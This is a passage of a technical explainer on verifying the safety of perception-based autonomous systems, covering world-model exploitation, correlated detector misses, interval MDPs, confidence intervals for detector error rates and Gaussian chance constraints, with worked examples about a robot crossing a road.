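An optimised policy can make the average error even less informative. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing world models, describes how a policy trained inside a model can use transitions the model gets wrong to earn high returns that don't carry over to the real environment. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) places this risk in regions with little data.

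Suppose the robot's planner can choose where to wait, and its model assumes a 10% miss rate everywhere. The planner minimises waiting time, so it selects places with few false alarms. A spot behind a parked lorry has very few because the camera can't see the road from there, but the blocked view also raises the real miss rate above 10%. The planner can therefore select the most dangerous spot on the kerb without any intention to deceive.

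*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversal, in which the model ranks one policy above another but the second does better in the real environment. The paper proves that some reversal exists whenever the policies include all small adjustments to some randomised policy, unless the policies rank identically in the model and the real environment, or are all equally good in one of them. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies doesn't rule out reversals. The theorem sets no minimum size for a reversal, and the paper notes that small, rare ones are unlikely to matter for safety. It therefore uses Lobel and Parr's bound to calculate how far ahead an agent can plan before a reversal of a given size becomes possible. With a worst-case error of 0.001 per step and an effective horizon of 100 steps, the largest possible reversal is about 9% of the maximum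 return.

Exploitation of model errors is not always severe in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task where a two-link arm swings upright, and found only small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that a short planning horizon and replanning at every step probably helped. Replanning corrects the agent's course when a prediction fails, but it can't undo a collision, and a safety guarantee still has to cover every step of the run.

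A true worst-case $e$ would hold for every policy, including one that exploits the model, but an average measured before optimisation may not hold for the finished policy. The engineer should at least measure the error again on the states that the finished policy visits.

### Errors that persist

The bound also requires the model to be accurate after every history. Fog that hides a vehicle once will probably hide it again, so one miss makes another more likely.

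The robot's collision risk of 0.001 per arrival assumes that misses are independent, so a detector with a 10% miss rate misses a vehicle twice with probability 0.01. If every miss comes from fog or a parked lorry that is still there at the second look, the probability of missing it twice is 0.1 and the collision risk rises to 0.01. Between these two cases, the risk is $0.01c$, where $c$ is the probability that the detector misses a vehicle on the second look after missing it on the first. A third look would cut the risk to 0.0001 if misses were independent, but would leave it at 0.01 in persistent fog.

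Testing the model on single images wouldn't reveal the problem, because its 10% miss probability is correct for each look taken alone. But after a first miss, the model puts the chance of another miss at 0.1 when the true chance in persistent fog is 1, so the total variation distance at that point is 0.9. Since the first miss has probability 0.1, the model underestimates the probability of a double miss by $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$.

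The gap grows much larger with more looks. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software drops the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A given run of 14 misses would have a probability of $10^{-14}$ if they were independent and occurred at the robot's rate of 10%, but it could be nearly as common as its cause if that cause persisted.

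*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows how much a tracker's estimates can depend on whether it treats detection errors as independent. In one recording, a laser-based detector lost a distant car for three time steps. If the tracker had previously given the car a 99.9% probability of existing and treated each miss as an independent event with a 5% chance, that probability would fall to 11% after the three misses. If it allowed for misses that persist, the probability would fall only to 87.5%.

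The harm from treating repeated evidence as independent varies. In a deliberate test, *RevealBelief* (2026) counted the same evidence about a scene four times. Its sets of possible scenes, which should have contained the true scene 90% of the time, contained it only 45% of the time. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) simulated perception errors with a shared cause and found that its sets, also built for 90%, still contained the truth 84% to 98% of the time. The assumed and true distributions were up to 0.74 apart in total variation, so a large distance allows a large loss of coverage but doesn't guarantee it.

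### Adding and multiplying failure probabilities

The *union bound* is the rule that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, even when failures depend on each other. If each of 100 crossings has a collision risk of at most 0.001, the risk of any collision is at most 0.1. When failures overlap, the sum counts some outcomes more than once, so it overestimates the risk. The bound $ne$ is a sum of this kind, with one term for each step.

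*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses the union bound, which adds up the chances that each estimate of a detector's error rates is wrong. The errors in these estimates are correlated, so the computed confidence is conservative and can be much lower than the real confidence.

Multiplying miss rates gives the probability that all the looks fail only if the misses are independent. Without that assumption, an engineer can say only that two looks with 10% miss rates both fail at most 10% of the time, which is the same bound as for one look. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains why engineers can easily be misled. If parts tend to fail together, multiplying their success rates understates the reliability of a system that needs every part to work, but multiplying their failure rates overstates the safety of a system in which one part backs up another.

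### When camera and LiDAR miss the same object

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests multiplying the failure rates of redundant components, such as object detectors on different sensors, if their failures are independent. Data in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, by Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), can be used to test for independence. They ran one detector on camera images and another on LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The table below shows the miss rates derived from their published shares, and its fourth column shows the product of the two rates.

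| Distance | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Both detectors miss distant objects more often, which explains some of the overall dependence. But within every distance band, joint misses are still more common than the product of the two detectors' miss rates, and within 10 m they are about 1.8 times as common. The rates would change with other detectors, and a "miss" here includes detecting an object but misjudging its position. The study didn't measure the effects of weather or lighting.

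Those effects could make matters worse. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light can overexpose a camera and saturate a LiDAR at the same time, significantly increasing safety violations. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes software delays and calibration errors, which can corrupt the combined sensor data while each sensor still appears to work. The robot at the kerb has less protection than these vehicles because it uses the same camera twice from the same place.

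### Adding the shared cause to the model

An engineer can repair the model by adding the cause of the misses to the state. Motro and Ghosh give each tracked object an extra yes-or-no feature, whether the detector can currently see it. At the crossing, if something blocks the view of 5% of oncoming vehicles for both looks, an overall miss rate of 10% means the detector misses about 5.3% of the vehicles in plain view. If those misses are independent, the probability of a double miss is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^2 \approx 0.053$, and the collision risk is about 0.005 per arrival.

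Testers need consecutive images of the same vehicles to find the 5%, because they can't tell blocked views from random misses in single images. The repair may also change little if the model already includes the main causes. Motro and Ghosh's extra feature raised a standard tracking score only from 86.4 to 86.6 with their strongest detector, perhaps because their tracker already accounted for objects blocking the view.

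Wider probability ranges are enough only if they include the detection probability after a miss. Cleaveland and colleagues give each state of their braking model a range for the probability of detection, but the states don't record earlier misses. If fog raises the chance of a second miss from 10% to nearly 100%, a range of 8% to 12% around the average miss rate won't include the higher figure.

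## Model checking when the probabilities are known only within intervals

Programs for *probabilistic model checking*, such as PRISM and Storm, work through a model's states instead of sampling runs. The calculation for the robot at the kerb is short enough to do by hand, which makes it easy to see what changes when the detector's miss rate is only an estimate.

### Computing the risk at the crossing

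The two-look rule determines the robot's action in every state, so the model of the crossing is a *Markov chain*, an MDP with only one action in each state. As before, a vehicle is coming with probability 0.1, and each look misses it with probability 0.1.

In PRISM's notation the property is $P_{=?}\,[F\ \textit{danger}]$. It asks for the probability that the chain eventually ($F$) reaches a state labelled "danger", which here means the robot is in the road with a vehicle coming. Let $V(s)$ be that probability starting from state $s$. It is 1 in a danger state, and 0 if the road is empty or the robot has decided to stay. In any other state it is an average over the possible next states:

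$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s,s')\,V(s').$$

Working backwards from the second look gives

$$\begin{aligned}
V(\text{vehicle, one clear look}) &= 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1\\
V(\text{vehicle, no looks yet}) &= 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.01\\
V(\text{arrival}) &= 0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.001.
\end{aligned}$$

This matches the earlier figure of one in 1,000 arrivals, which assumes that the two misses are independent.

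Most models contain loops, so there is no last step to work backwards from. Suppose the robot waits for the traffic to change after a "vehicle" report and starts again, instead of giving up. Each attempt ends in a dangerous crossing with probability 0.001, in a safe crossing with probability $0.9 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.812$, and otherwise in another attempt. *Value iteration* starts with $V = 0$ everywhere outside the danger states and applies the equation repeatedly. With each further attempt counted, the computed risk rises from 0.001 to 0.00119 to 0.00122 and settles at 0.00123. It approaches the answer from below, so a program that stops too early slightly understates the risk.

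In an MDP with several actions, a planner looking for the safest policy takes the action with the lowest $V$ at each step. If the actions represent things the engineer has not specified, such as whether an approaching driver brakes, a verifier takes the action with the highest $V$.

### A table of errors in place of the camera

The robot's detector has a single miss rate, but a real perception network makes many kinds of error, and how often it makes each one depends on the state. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, found a simple way to put such a network into a model checker. They studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, takes a camera image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. The researchers divided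 the distance into five ranges and the heading into three, ran the network on 11,108 labelled images, and counted how often it confused one range with another. This count is called a *confusion matrix*. Dividing each row by its total gives the probability of each estimate in each true state:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
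| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These probabilities replace both the camera and the network. The size of the table depends only on how many different estimates the network can give, so a larger network doesn't make the model harder to check. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to compute the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps. The researchers also tested a guard that rejects an image when certain neuron values suggest an error. The guard accepted 82% of the images and lowered the model's probability of failure.

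The method assumes that the test images are independent samples of what the aircraft will encounter and that conditions don't change. It also treats the measured frequencies as the true probabilities, which is most questionable where the table has a zero. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' model code, included in the extended version of the study, the aircraft turns left if the network classifies it as centred and pointing right. If it is actually pointing left, the turn takes it past the permitted angle, which the model counts as an immediate failure. The network never made that heading error in 2,101 images, so the model gives it a probability of zero, but the data show only that the rate is below about 0.14%, with 95% confidence.

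The researchers knew that the table is only an estimate, and they used a second program, FACT, to compute confidence intervals for the probability of failure. FACT left out the transitions that never occurred in the data and couldn't get past four steps in two hours.

### Why a more sensitive detector can be less safe

Once the model includes the detector's errors, an engineer can check whether improving the detector's score makes the whole system safer. *Recall* is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and developers of safety-critical systems often try to maximise it. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter based on papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, describes a car that must stop at a crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop otherwise. A detector tuned for high recall also reports pedestrians who aren't there, so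 the car becomes less likely to meet the second requirement.

This example depends on counting a needless stop as a violation, whereas for the robot a false alarm only causes a delay. The result can still hold for the robot. Suppose an engineer lowers the detection threshold, which cuts the miss rate from 10% to 8% and raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 30%. If the robot gives up after a "vehicle" report, its risk per arrival falls from 0.001 to 0.00064. If it keeps trying until it crosses, its risk per crossing rises from 0.00123 to 0.00145, because the extra false alarms increase the number of attempts per crossing from 1.2 to 2.3 on average, and each attempt is another chance of a double miss.

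The chapter also argues that the table should record only the errors that affect the policy. A car that stops for any group of pedestrians doesn't need to detect each pedestrian in it. The chapter therefore builds confusion matrices for statements such as "there is a pedestrian", which makes the analysis less conservative.

### From a miss rate to a range

Suppose the robot's 10% miss rate comes from a test in which the detector missed 20 of 200 vehicles. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* contains every miss rate that would not make this result too surprising. Its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which 20 or fewer misses would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which 20 or more would:

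$$\sum_{k=0}^{20}\binom{200}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{200-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=20}^{200}\binom{200}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{200-k}=0.025.$$

The solutions are $p_L \approx 0.062$ and $p_U \approx 0.150$. The usual textbook approximation, 10% plus or minus 4.2 points, gives a slightly narrower range, but over repeated tests it can contain the true rate less than 95% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

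The risk at the crossing now also ranges from $0.1 \times 0.062^2 \approx 0.0004$ to $0.1 \times 0.150^2 \approx 0.0023$. The worst case is more than twice the original figure, although nothing about the detector has changed. With 200 misses in 2,000 trials, the interval would narrow to between 8.7% and 11.4%, and the worst case would be 0.0013.

The probability that a vehicle is coming is usually an estimate too, so the engineer needs both intervals to contain the true probabilities. Giving each interval 97.5% confidence keeps the overall confidence at 95% or more. If this estimate also comes from 20 cases in 200, both upper ends rise to about 15.8%, and the worst-case risk becomes $0.158^3 \approx 0.0039$.

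### Interval MDPs and robust value iteration

In an interval MDP, the lower bounds for an action must add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, so that at least one set of probabilities fits between them. Write $\Delta(s,a)$ for all the distributions that fit. *Robust value iteration* uses the worst of them at every step:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \min_{a}\ \max_{p \in \Delta(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V_k(s').$$

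Here $V$ is again the probability of danger. The policy chooses the action $a$, and the verifier then chooses the distribution $p$ that gives this action the highest probability of danger. For a fixed policy, only the maximum over $p$ remains.

Take a single step in which an approaching driver may do three things:

| Driver | Allowed probability | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 0.5–0.7 | 0.001 |
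| Keeps the same speed | 0.2–0.4 | 0.01 |
| Speeds up | 0.05–0.2 | 0.05 |

The verifier first gives each outcome its lower bound, which uses 0.75 of the probability. It then gives as much as possible of the remaining 0.25 to the most dangerous outcome, speeding up, which reaches its upper bound after receiving 0.15. The verifier gives the last 0.10 to keeping the same speed. The worst distribution is therefore 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the risk is $0.0005 + 0.003 + 0.01 = 0.0135$. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the risk would have been 0.0086.

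This sort-and-fill method saves a great deal of work because it avoids listing every extreme distribution. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the number of extreme distributions grows exponentially with the number of next states. By the paper's formula, 21 next states can have almost 3.9 million of them.

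The verifier can choose a different distribution at each step, depending on everything that has happened so far. The robot's worst-case risk of 0.0023 therefore also covers a detector whose miss rate drifts between 6.2% and 15.0%, but not one that almost always misses again after a first miss. FACT treats each unknown probability as one fixed number throughout the run, which can give a tighter answer but is much harder to compute.

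Whether a range includes zero can determine whether a guarantee holds. Suppose the robot keeps trying until it crosses. If an empty road gives two clear looks with a probability of at least 0.01 on each attempt, and each attempt has a fresh chance of an empty road, the robot will eventually cross with probability 1. If the range includes zero, the probability could be zero on every attempt, and in that worst case the robot never crosses. Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP *stable* if each transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero. They prove that checking a stable model against properties of endless runs reduces to ordinary MDP analysis. Other models need the methods used for games against an opponent.

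*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* also uses intervals in models where the agent has to act on a belief.

### Building a conservative model of a detector

A range around an average miss rate isn't enough if the rate varies within the group of states it describes. A detector may find 95% of vehicles at 20 m and 60% at 40 m. If the model has a single state for that stretch of road, the average will be too optimistic at the far end. Cleaveland and colleagues designed their method to handle both this problem and limited data. They note that the taxiing study accounted only for limited data and that Badithela's work accounted for neither.

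The method starts with a model of the car and its controller that already includes every movement the real car can make. It then builds an interval model of the detector in three steps and combines the two models.

1. **Binning.** They divide the states into bins, such as 5 m ranges of distance. The bins can have equal widths or contain equal numbers of test images.

2. **Intervals.** They compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin. They use the union bound to cover all the bins at once, dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of bins. For 95% confidence with ten bins, each interval needs 99.5% confidence. A bin with 20 misses in 200 trials then has a range of about 5% to 17% for the miss rate, instead of 6.2% to 15.0%.

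3. **Enlargement.** They fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the detection results from all the bins. For each bin they take the difference between the highest and lowest points of the curve, $\delta$, and widen the interval by $\delta$ at both ends. The average detection probability lies between the lowest and highest values in the bin. If those values differ by no more than $\delta$, neither can be more than $\delta$ away from the average.

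In one of their tests, the detection probability at distance $x$ metres is $1/(1+e^{0.1(x-35)})$, which is about 92% at 10 m, 50% at 35 m and 8% at 60 m. A bin from 34.5 to 35.5 m needs an enlargement of 2.5 percentage points, one from 32.5 to 37.5 m needs 12, and one from 25 to 45 m needs 46.

Their theorem states that, with at least the chosen confidence, the real system's probability of safety lies between the lowest and highest probabilities computed for the joined model. The proof works one step at a time. If every interval contains the true detection probabilities for its bin, the real distribution of next states is among those the model allows, wherever the car is, so the verifier's worst case is no safer than the real system. The correction for the number of bins limits the chance that one or more intervals are wrong.

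### The braking tests

The researchers tested the method on a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The car brakes only when the latest image produces a detection, and it brakes lightly or fully depending on its speed and distance. The safety property requires the car to stay more than 5 m from the obstacle. In both tests the car started 50 m away at 20 m/s (72 km/h).

The first test used a synthetic detector that followed the curve above exactly, so the researchers knew the true detection probabilities. The second used a version of the neural network YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To build the model, they drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s and collected 181,000 detection results. They then ran the braking system 500 times, and the car crashed 330 times, which puts the true probability of a crash between 62% and 70% with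 95% confidence. The aim was to find out whether the verifier's range would contain the true probability, so the test was useful even though the car was too unsafe for a real road.

The table shows when each method's range contained the observed probability of safety.

| Method | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Measured detection rates, no intervals | Much like the next row, but with narrower ranges | Never |
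| Intervals without enlargement | Only with very small bins | Only with small bins |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic curve | Almost the same result as the true probabilities | Not with small bins |
| Intervals with enlargement (Cleaveland and colleagues) | With every bin width | With every bin width |

The method without intervals, which Badithela and colleagues had used, failed at every bin width with the real network. A verifier that reports too high a probability of safety is dangerous because an engineer may rely on it to approve the car. The logistic curve's intervals did well in the first test because the detector followed a logistic curve. Those intervals describe uncertainty about which logistic curve fits best, and they don't allow for a detector that follows another kind of curve.

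The full method's ranges were quite wide with large bins. In the synthetic test, the researchers also tried only 70% of the full enlargement, and the range still contained the truth. One likely reason is that the average in a bin often lies near the middle of the true range, so about half of $\delta$ on each side would be enough.

The CARLA test does not fully match the theorem's assumptions. A Clopper-Pearson interval assumes independent trials, but each run produced about 360 consecutive images of the same car. A 5 m bin would hold roughly 4,300 images from only 500 runs. If all the images from one run in a bin gave the same result, the bin would contain only 500 independent trials, and its interval would be about a third as wide as it should be. The ranges contained the truth anyway, perhaps because the enlargement was greater than necessary. An engineer could avoid the problem by using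 one image per run in each bin.

### The assumption about the fitted curve

The theorem assumes that $\delta$, which comes from the fitted curve, is at least as large as the true variation within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues say that in practice this means assuming the true detection probabilities follow some logistic curve. They report that the assumption largely held in their tests, and leave theoretical analysis of it to future work.

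A logistic curve in distance can only rise or only fall, but a real detector's detection rate can do both. The thesis chapter reports counts from a test of a LiDAR detector on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings. The detector found 64% of pedestrians up to 10 m away, 66% of those between 11 and 20 m, and 60% of those between 31 and 40 m. The rise is small, but no logistic curve in distance can reproduce both it and the later fall.

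A narrow dip in the detection rate would be worse. Suppose a detector finds 95% of vehicles between 20 and 25 m, except in one metre of road where glare reduces the rate to 50%. The average for the bin is 86%. If the fitted curve falls by three points across the bin, a large test will give a range of about 83% to 89%, far above the true rate in the glare. Collecting more images will not help because it only narrows the interval around the average. Dividing the bin into one-metre pieces would reveal the dip. The dip may matter little to a car that drives straight through, but a robot looking twice at a vehicle stopped in the glare would have a 50% chance of detecting it in each image.

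The chosen confidence covers bad luck in the sample but not this kind of error, because the theorem takes $\delta$ as given. Even if the true curve is logistic, the fitted one may be too flat. An alternative is to assume a limit on how fast the detection probability can change per metre and multiply that limit by the bin width. Bahmani and colleagues mention such limits, called *Lipschitz* constants, among the ways to build interval models from data. A Lipschitz limit allows for dips and bumps, but someone has to justify it, which is difficult for a large neural network in changing light.

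### The cost of more bins

Smaller bins need less enlargement, but each one contains less data. Suppose the engineer divides the robot's 200 test images into ten distance bins, with 2 misses among the 20 images in each. At 99.5% confidence, the miss rate in a bin could be anything from 0.4% to 41%. The worst-case risk at the crossing rises from 0.0023 to about 0.017, mostly because each bin has so few images.

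The number of bins grows very quickly with the number of state variables. Dividing each of four variables into twenty ranges gives 160,000 bins, and labelling 200 images for each bin would require 32 million labelled images. Correcting for the number of bins has a much smaller effect. With 160,000 bins, the correction makes each interval only about 2.6 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval from the same data.

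One way to save data is to choose regions of the state space that keep the error bounds small, instead of cutting it into equal pieces. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this using recorded perception errors. Another way is to store separate ranges for different parts of the state, instead of one range for every combination. Nazeri and Soudjani (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, did this for systems whose movements they learned from noisy data. Their models needed up to 23 times less memory than a leading method that uses a single large table. They also guaranteed a probability of success up to 25 percentage points higher, in tests that included a pendulum and a robot with four state variables.

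### Separate models for separate conditions

A detector's error rates may also change with the weather or the light, and pooling all the test images hides this. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues returned to TaxiNet and separated bright images from dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They built one confusion matrix for each condition and analysed journeys of two 20-step stretches. The aircraft started on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, with a probability of at least 0.9.

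| Lighting | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled images | 30.7% |

The pooled model redraws the lighting at every step. Its figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. An operator who saw the separate figures might use the system only in good light.

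The separate models also make long journeys faster to check. For each condition, the researchers compute a summary that gives, for each starting state, the probability of failure and the probability of ending in each other state. They can then combine the summaries in any order by matrix multiplication. The TaxiNet summaries took 80 seconds to compute and only had to be computed once. Without them, PRISM needed 482 seconds to check a single journey of 64 bright stretches.

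When the order of the conditions isn't known in advance, the researchers look for a set of positions such that an aircraft that starts any stretch in the set also ends it there, unless it fails. If every stretch that starts in this set has a failure probability of at most $\epsilon$, then $k$ stretches in any order have a failure probability of at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$. For bright stretches alone they could use $\epsilon = 0.01$, which gives at most 9.6% after ten stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches they needed $\epsilon = 0.306$, and the bound reaches 84% after five. The bound isn't tight, but it shows how much the guarantee depends on keeping the aircraft out of the dark.

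The same analysis of a simulated model race car found that a loop of four right turns had a worst-case failure probability of 6.9%, compared with 33.8% for four left turns. Watson and colleagues advise treating the exact figures with caution, because the models are highly simplified, and paying more attention to differences like this one.

Their tables contain measured frequencies without confidence intervals, and they assume that error rates are constant within each bin. An engineer could replace each table with an interval model built with Cleaveland and colleagues' method, but would then need enough images for every bin in every condition. The result would still cover only the listed conditions. With one table for bright light and one for dark, the model has no error rates for a wet taxiway that reflects a low sun.

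## Chance constraints and the distribution they rely on

A robot planning its own path has to compare many candidates quickly. The planner in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) simulates 400 candidate plans twenty times a second, which leaves no time to run a model checker on each one. Many planners instead use a *chance constraint*, which requires the probability of violating a safety condition to stay below a set limit. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (Majumdar and Tedrake, 2017) traces the idea to work by Charnes and Cooper in 1959, which roboticists took up in the 2000s. The check is fast if the planner assumes that errors follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian.

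### One step or a whole trajectory

Let $C_t$ be the event that the robot violates the safety condition at time step $t$ of a plan with $n$ steps. A *single* chance constraint limits the risk at each step, and a *joint* one limits the risk over the whole plan:

$$P(C_t) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } t, \qquad\qquad P(C_1 \cup C_2 \cup \dots \cup C_n) \le \Delta.$$

People near the robot care about the joint risk of a collision at any point in the plan, but planners often limit only the risk at each step. Serfling and colleagues allow a 5% risk of collision at each of the 40 steps in a two-second plan. If the steps were independent and each used its full allowance, the robot would collide in 87% of such plans. If one persistent error caused all the collisions, the robot would collide in 5%. *U-OBCA* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) limits the risk for each step and each obstacle separately,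 so the total risk can also grow with the number of obstacles.

The probability is usually an average over everything the robot might observe, which some critics consider the wrong quantity for a single decision.

### The Gaussian margin

Suppose again that the robot must stay at least 5 m from any moving vehicle. The error in its distance estimate now follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the robot plans to stay $5 + m$ metres away, it violates the requirement when the error uses up the margin $m$. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian,

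$$P(\text{violation}) = \Phi(-m/\sigma) \le \delta \quad\text{exactly when}\quad m \ge z\sigma, \quad z = \Phi^{-1}(1-\delta).$$

The multiplier $z$ is 1.64 for a risk of 5%, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. With $\sigma = 0.2$ m and a limit of 0.1%, the robot needs a margin of 0.62 m. A Gaussian has no largest value, so a wider margin reduces the risk but never removes it.

In two or three dimensions, only the error along the line to the obstacle matters. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the position error and $n$ is a unit vector along that line, the variance to use is $n^\top \Sigma\, n$. This is exact for a flat obstacle and approximate for a curved one. *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second variance for the error of a neural network that predicts distances. If the two errors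 are independent, standard deviations of 0.2 m and 0.1 m combine to 0.22 m.

The margin grows and shrinks with the robot's uncertainty, unlike a fixed safety distance. *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025) notes that greater uncertainty makes the robot react earlier, but also take longer paths and use more control effort.

### Dividing a risk budget

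The union bound turns a joint constraint into single ones. If step $t$ has a risk of at most $\delta_t$, the plan is safe enough whenever

$$\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_n \le \Delta.$$

Dividing a budget of 0.1% equally over 100 steps leaves 0.001% for each. The multiplier rises from 3.09 to 4.26 and the robot's margin from 0.62 m to 0.85 m. The increase is modest because a Gaussian has thin tails.

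Equal shares waste risk on steps where the robot is nowhere near a vehicle. In 2008 Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams at MIT published a method called iterative risk allocation. It starts with equal shares, then moves risk from steps that don't need it to steps where the constraint is holding the robot back. If a vehicle is close on only five of the 100 steps, each of those five can have a risk of almost 0.02%, and the margin falls to 0.71 m.

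A planner can divide the risk among obstacles in the same way. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares two earlier planners on a simulated robot among ten randomly placed obstacles. The planner that divided the risk equally found a valid path in 13% of trials, while the one that set each obstacle's share according to its collision risk found one in 25%.

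Replanning makes the total risk tolerance harder to divide, because each new plan uses part of it. *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (2026) therefore divides the tolerance over planning cycles, using an estimated upper limit on their number. If a robot arm needs more cycles than that, the total no longer bounds the risk over the whole task.

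### When the distribution is wrong

A plan built for a 0.1% risk uses a margin of $z = 3.09$ assumed standard deviations. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, the margin is only 1.545 true standard deviations wide, and the risk is $\Phi(-1.545) \approx 6.1\%$, although the robot would still calculate 0.1%.

With a stricter limit, the same mistake makes the actual risk exceed the limit by a larger factor. When the allowed risk is divided over 100 steps, the mistake raises the risk per step from 0.001% to about 1.6%, more than 1,600 times the limit. The union bound over the 100 steps then exceeds 100%.

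The distribution can also have the right mean and standard deviation but the wrong shape. Suppose the distance estimate is usually good, but 1% of the time the perception system confuses two vehicles and the error is much larger. We can model this as a mixture of two Gaussians with an overall standard deviation of $\sigma$, where the rare component has a standard deviation of $6\sigma$. A margin of $3.09\sigma$ then gives a risk of 0.31%, three times the limit. Widening the margin to $4.26\sigma$, which should reduce the risk to 0.001%, reduces it only to 0.24%.

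Chen and colleagues found errors distributed roughly this way when they trained networks to predict the distance between an obstacle and the space a robot arm sweeps through as it moves. When they used one standard deviation for all predictions, 72% to 80% of errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a Gaussian. But only 96.2% to 96.5% fell within three, compared with 99.7%, so errors larger than that were at least 13 times as common as under a Gaussian. Networks trained to predict a separate standard deviation for each case came much closer, with 99.4% to 99.5% of errors within three, though larger errors were still about twice as common as under a Gaussian.

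The researchers then had a simulated arm reach a goal among moving obstacles, whose positions it knew only from noisy observations. Over 100 scenarios, it collided in 28% with no margin, 17% with a margin of one standard deviation and 9% with two. Under the Gaussian model, two standard deviations correspond to a risk of 2.3%, but that figure applies to one obstacle and one short segment of the path, while the 9% covers a whole run. The test therefore shows that the margin helps, but not how accurate the 2.3% is. The team also ran the planner on a real arm, which avoided foam pool noodles, but reported collision rates only for the simulations. They call the Gaussian a working model and don't claim that it is the true distribution of the errors.

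Serfling and colleagues compared predicted and measured risk for a simulated robot driving along a corridor full of pedestrians. They deliberately made the robot's estimates of its own position and of the pedestrians' movements overconfident. In the densest crowd, the planner predicted an average collision risk of 0.09% per time step, but the robot was too close to someone in 4.82% of time steps. That was just within the nominal limit of 5%, but more than fifty times the predicted risk.

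Chance constraints are also often too conservative. Serfling and colleagues cite four studies in which robots collided much less often than their chance constraints allowed. Approximations such as the union bound can add a hidden safety margin, but it may not be large enough to compensate for a wrong distribution.

Learned perception can further weaken a chance constraint's link to a real probability. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) uses a network to predict how much clearance a robot will have, with a variance for each prediction. The paper defines a chance constraint on the clearance, then replaces the probability with an approximate risk score that is quicker to compute. This score isn't a bound on the probability of a collision, though a low score may still lead to good driving.

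### Bounds without probabilities

One way to avoid relying on a distribution is to plan for every error up to a fixed size. Majumdar and Tedrake chose this approach because chance-constrained methods could typically handle only linear dynamics and Gaussian uncertainty. For each manoeuvre, they computed a "funnel", a region the robot cannot leave as long as disturbances stay within their bounds. They used these funnels to fly a small aeroplane around obstacles at about 12 mph.

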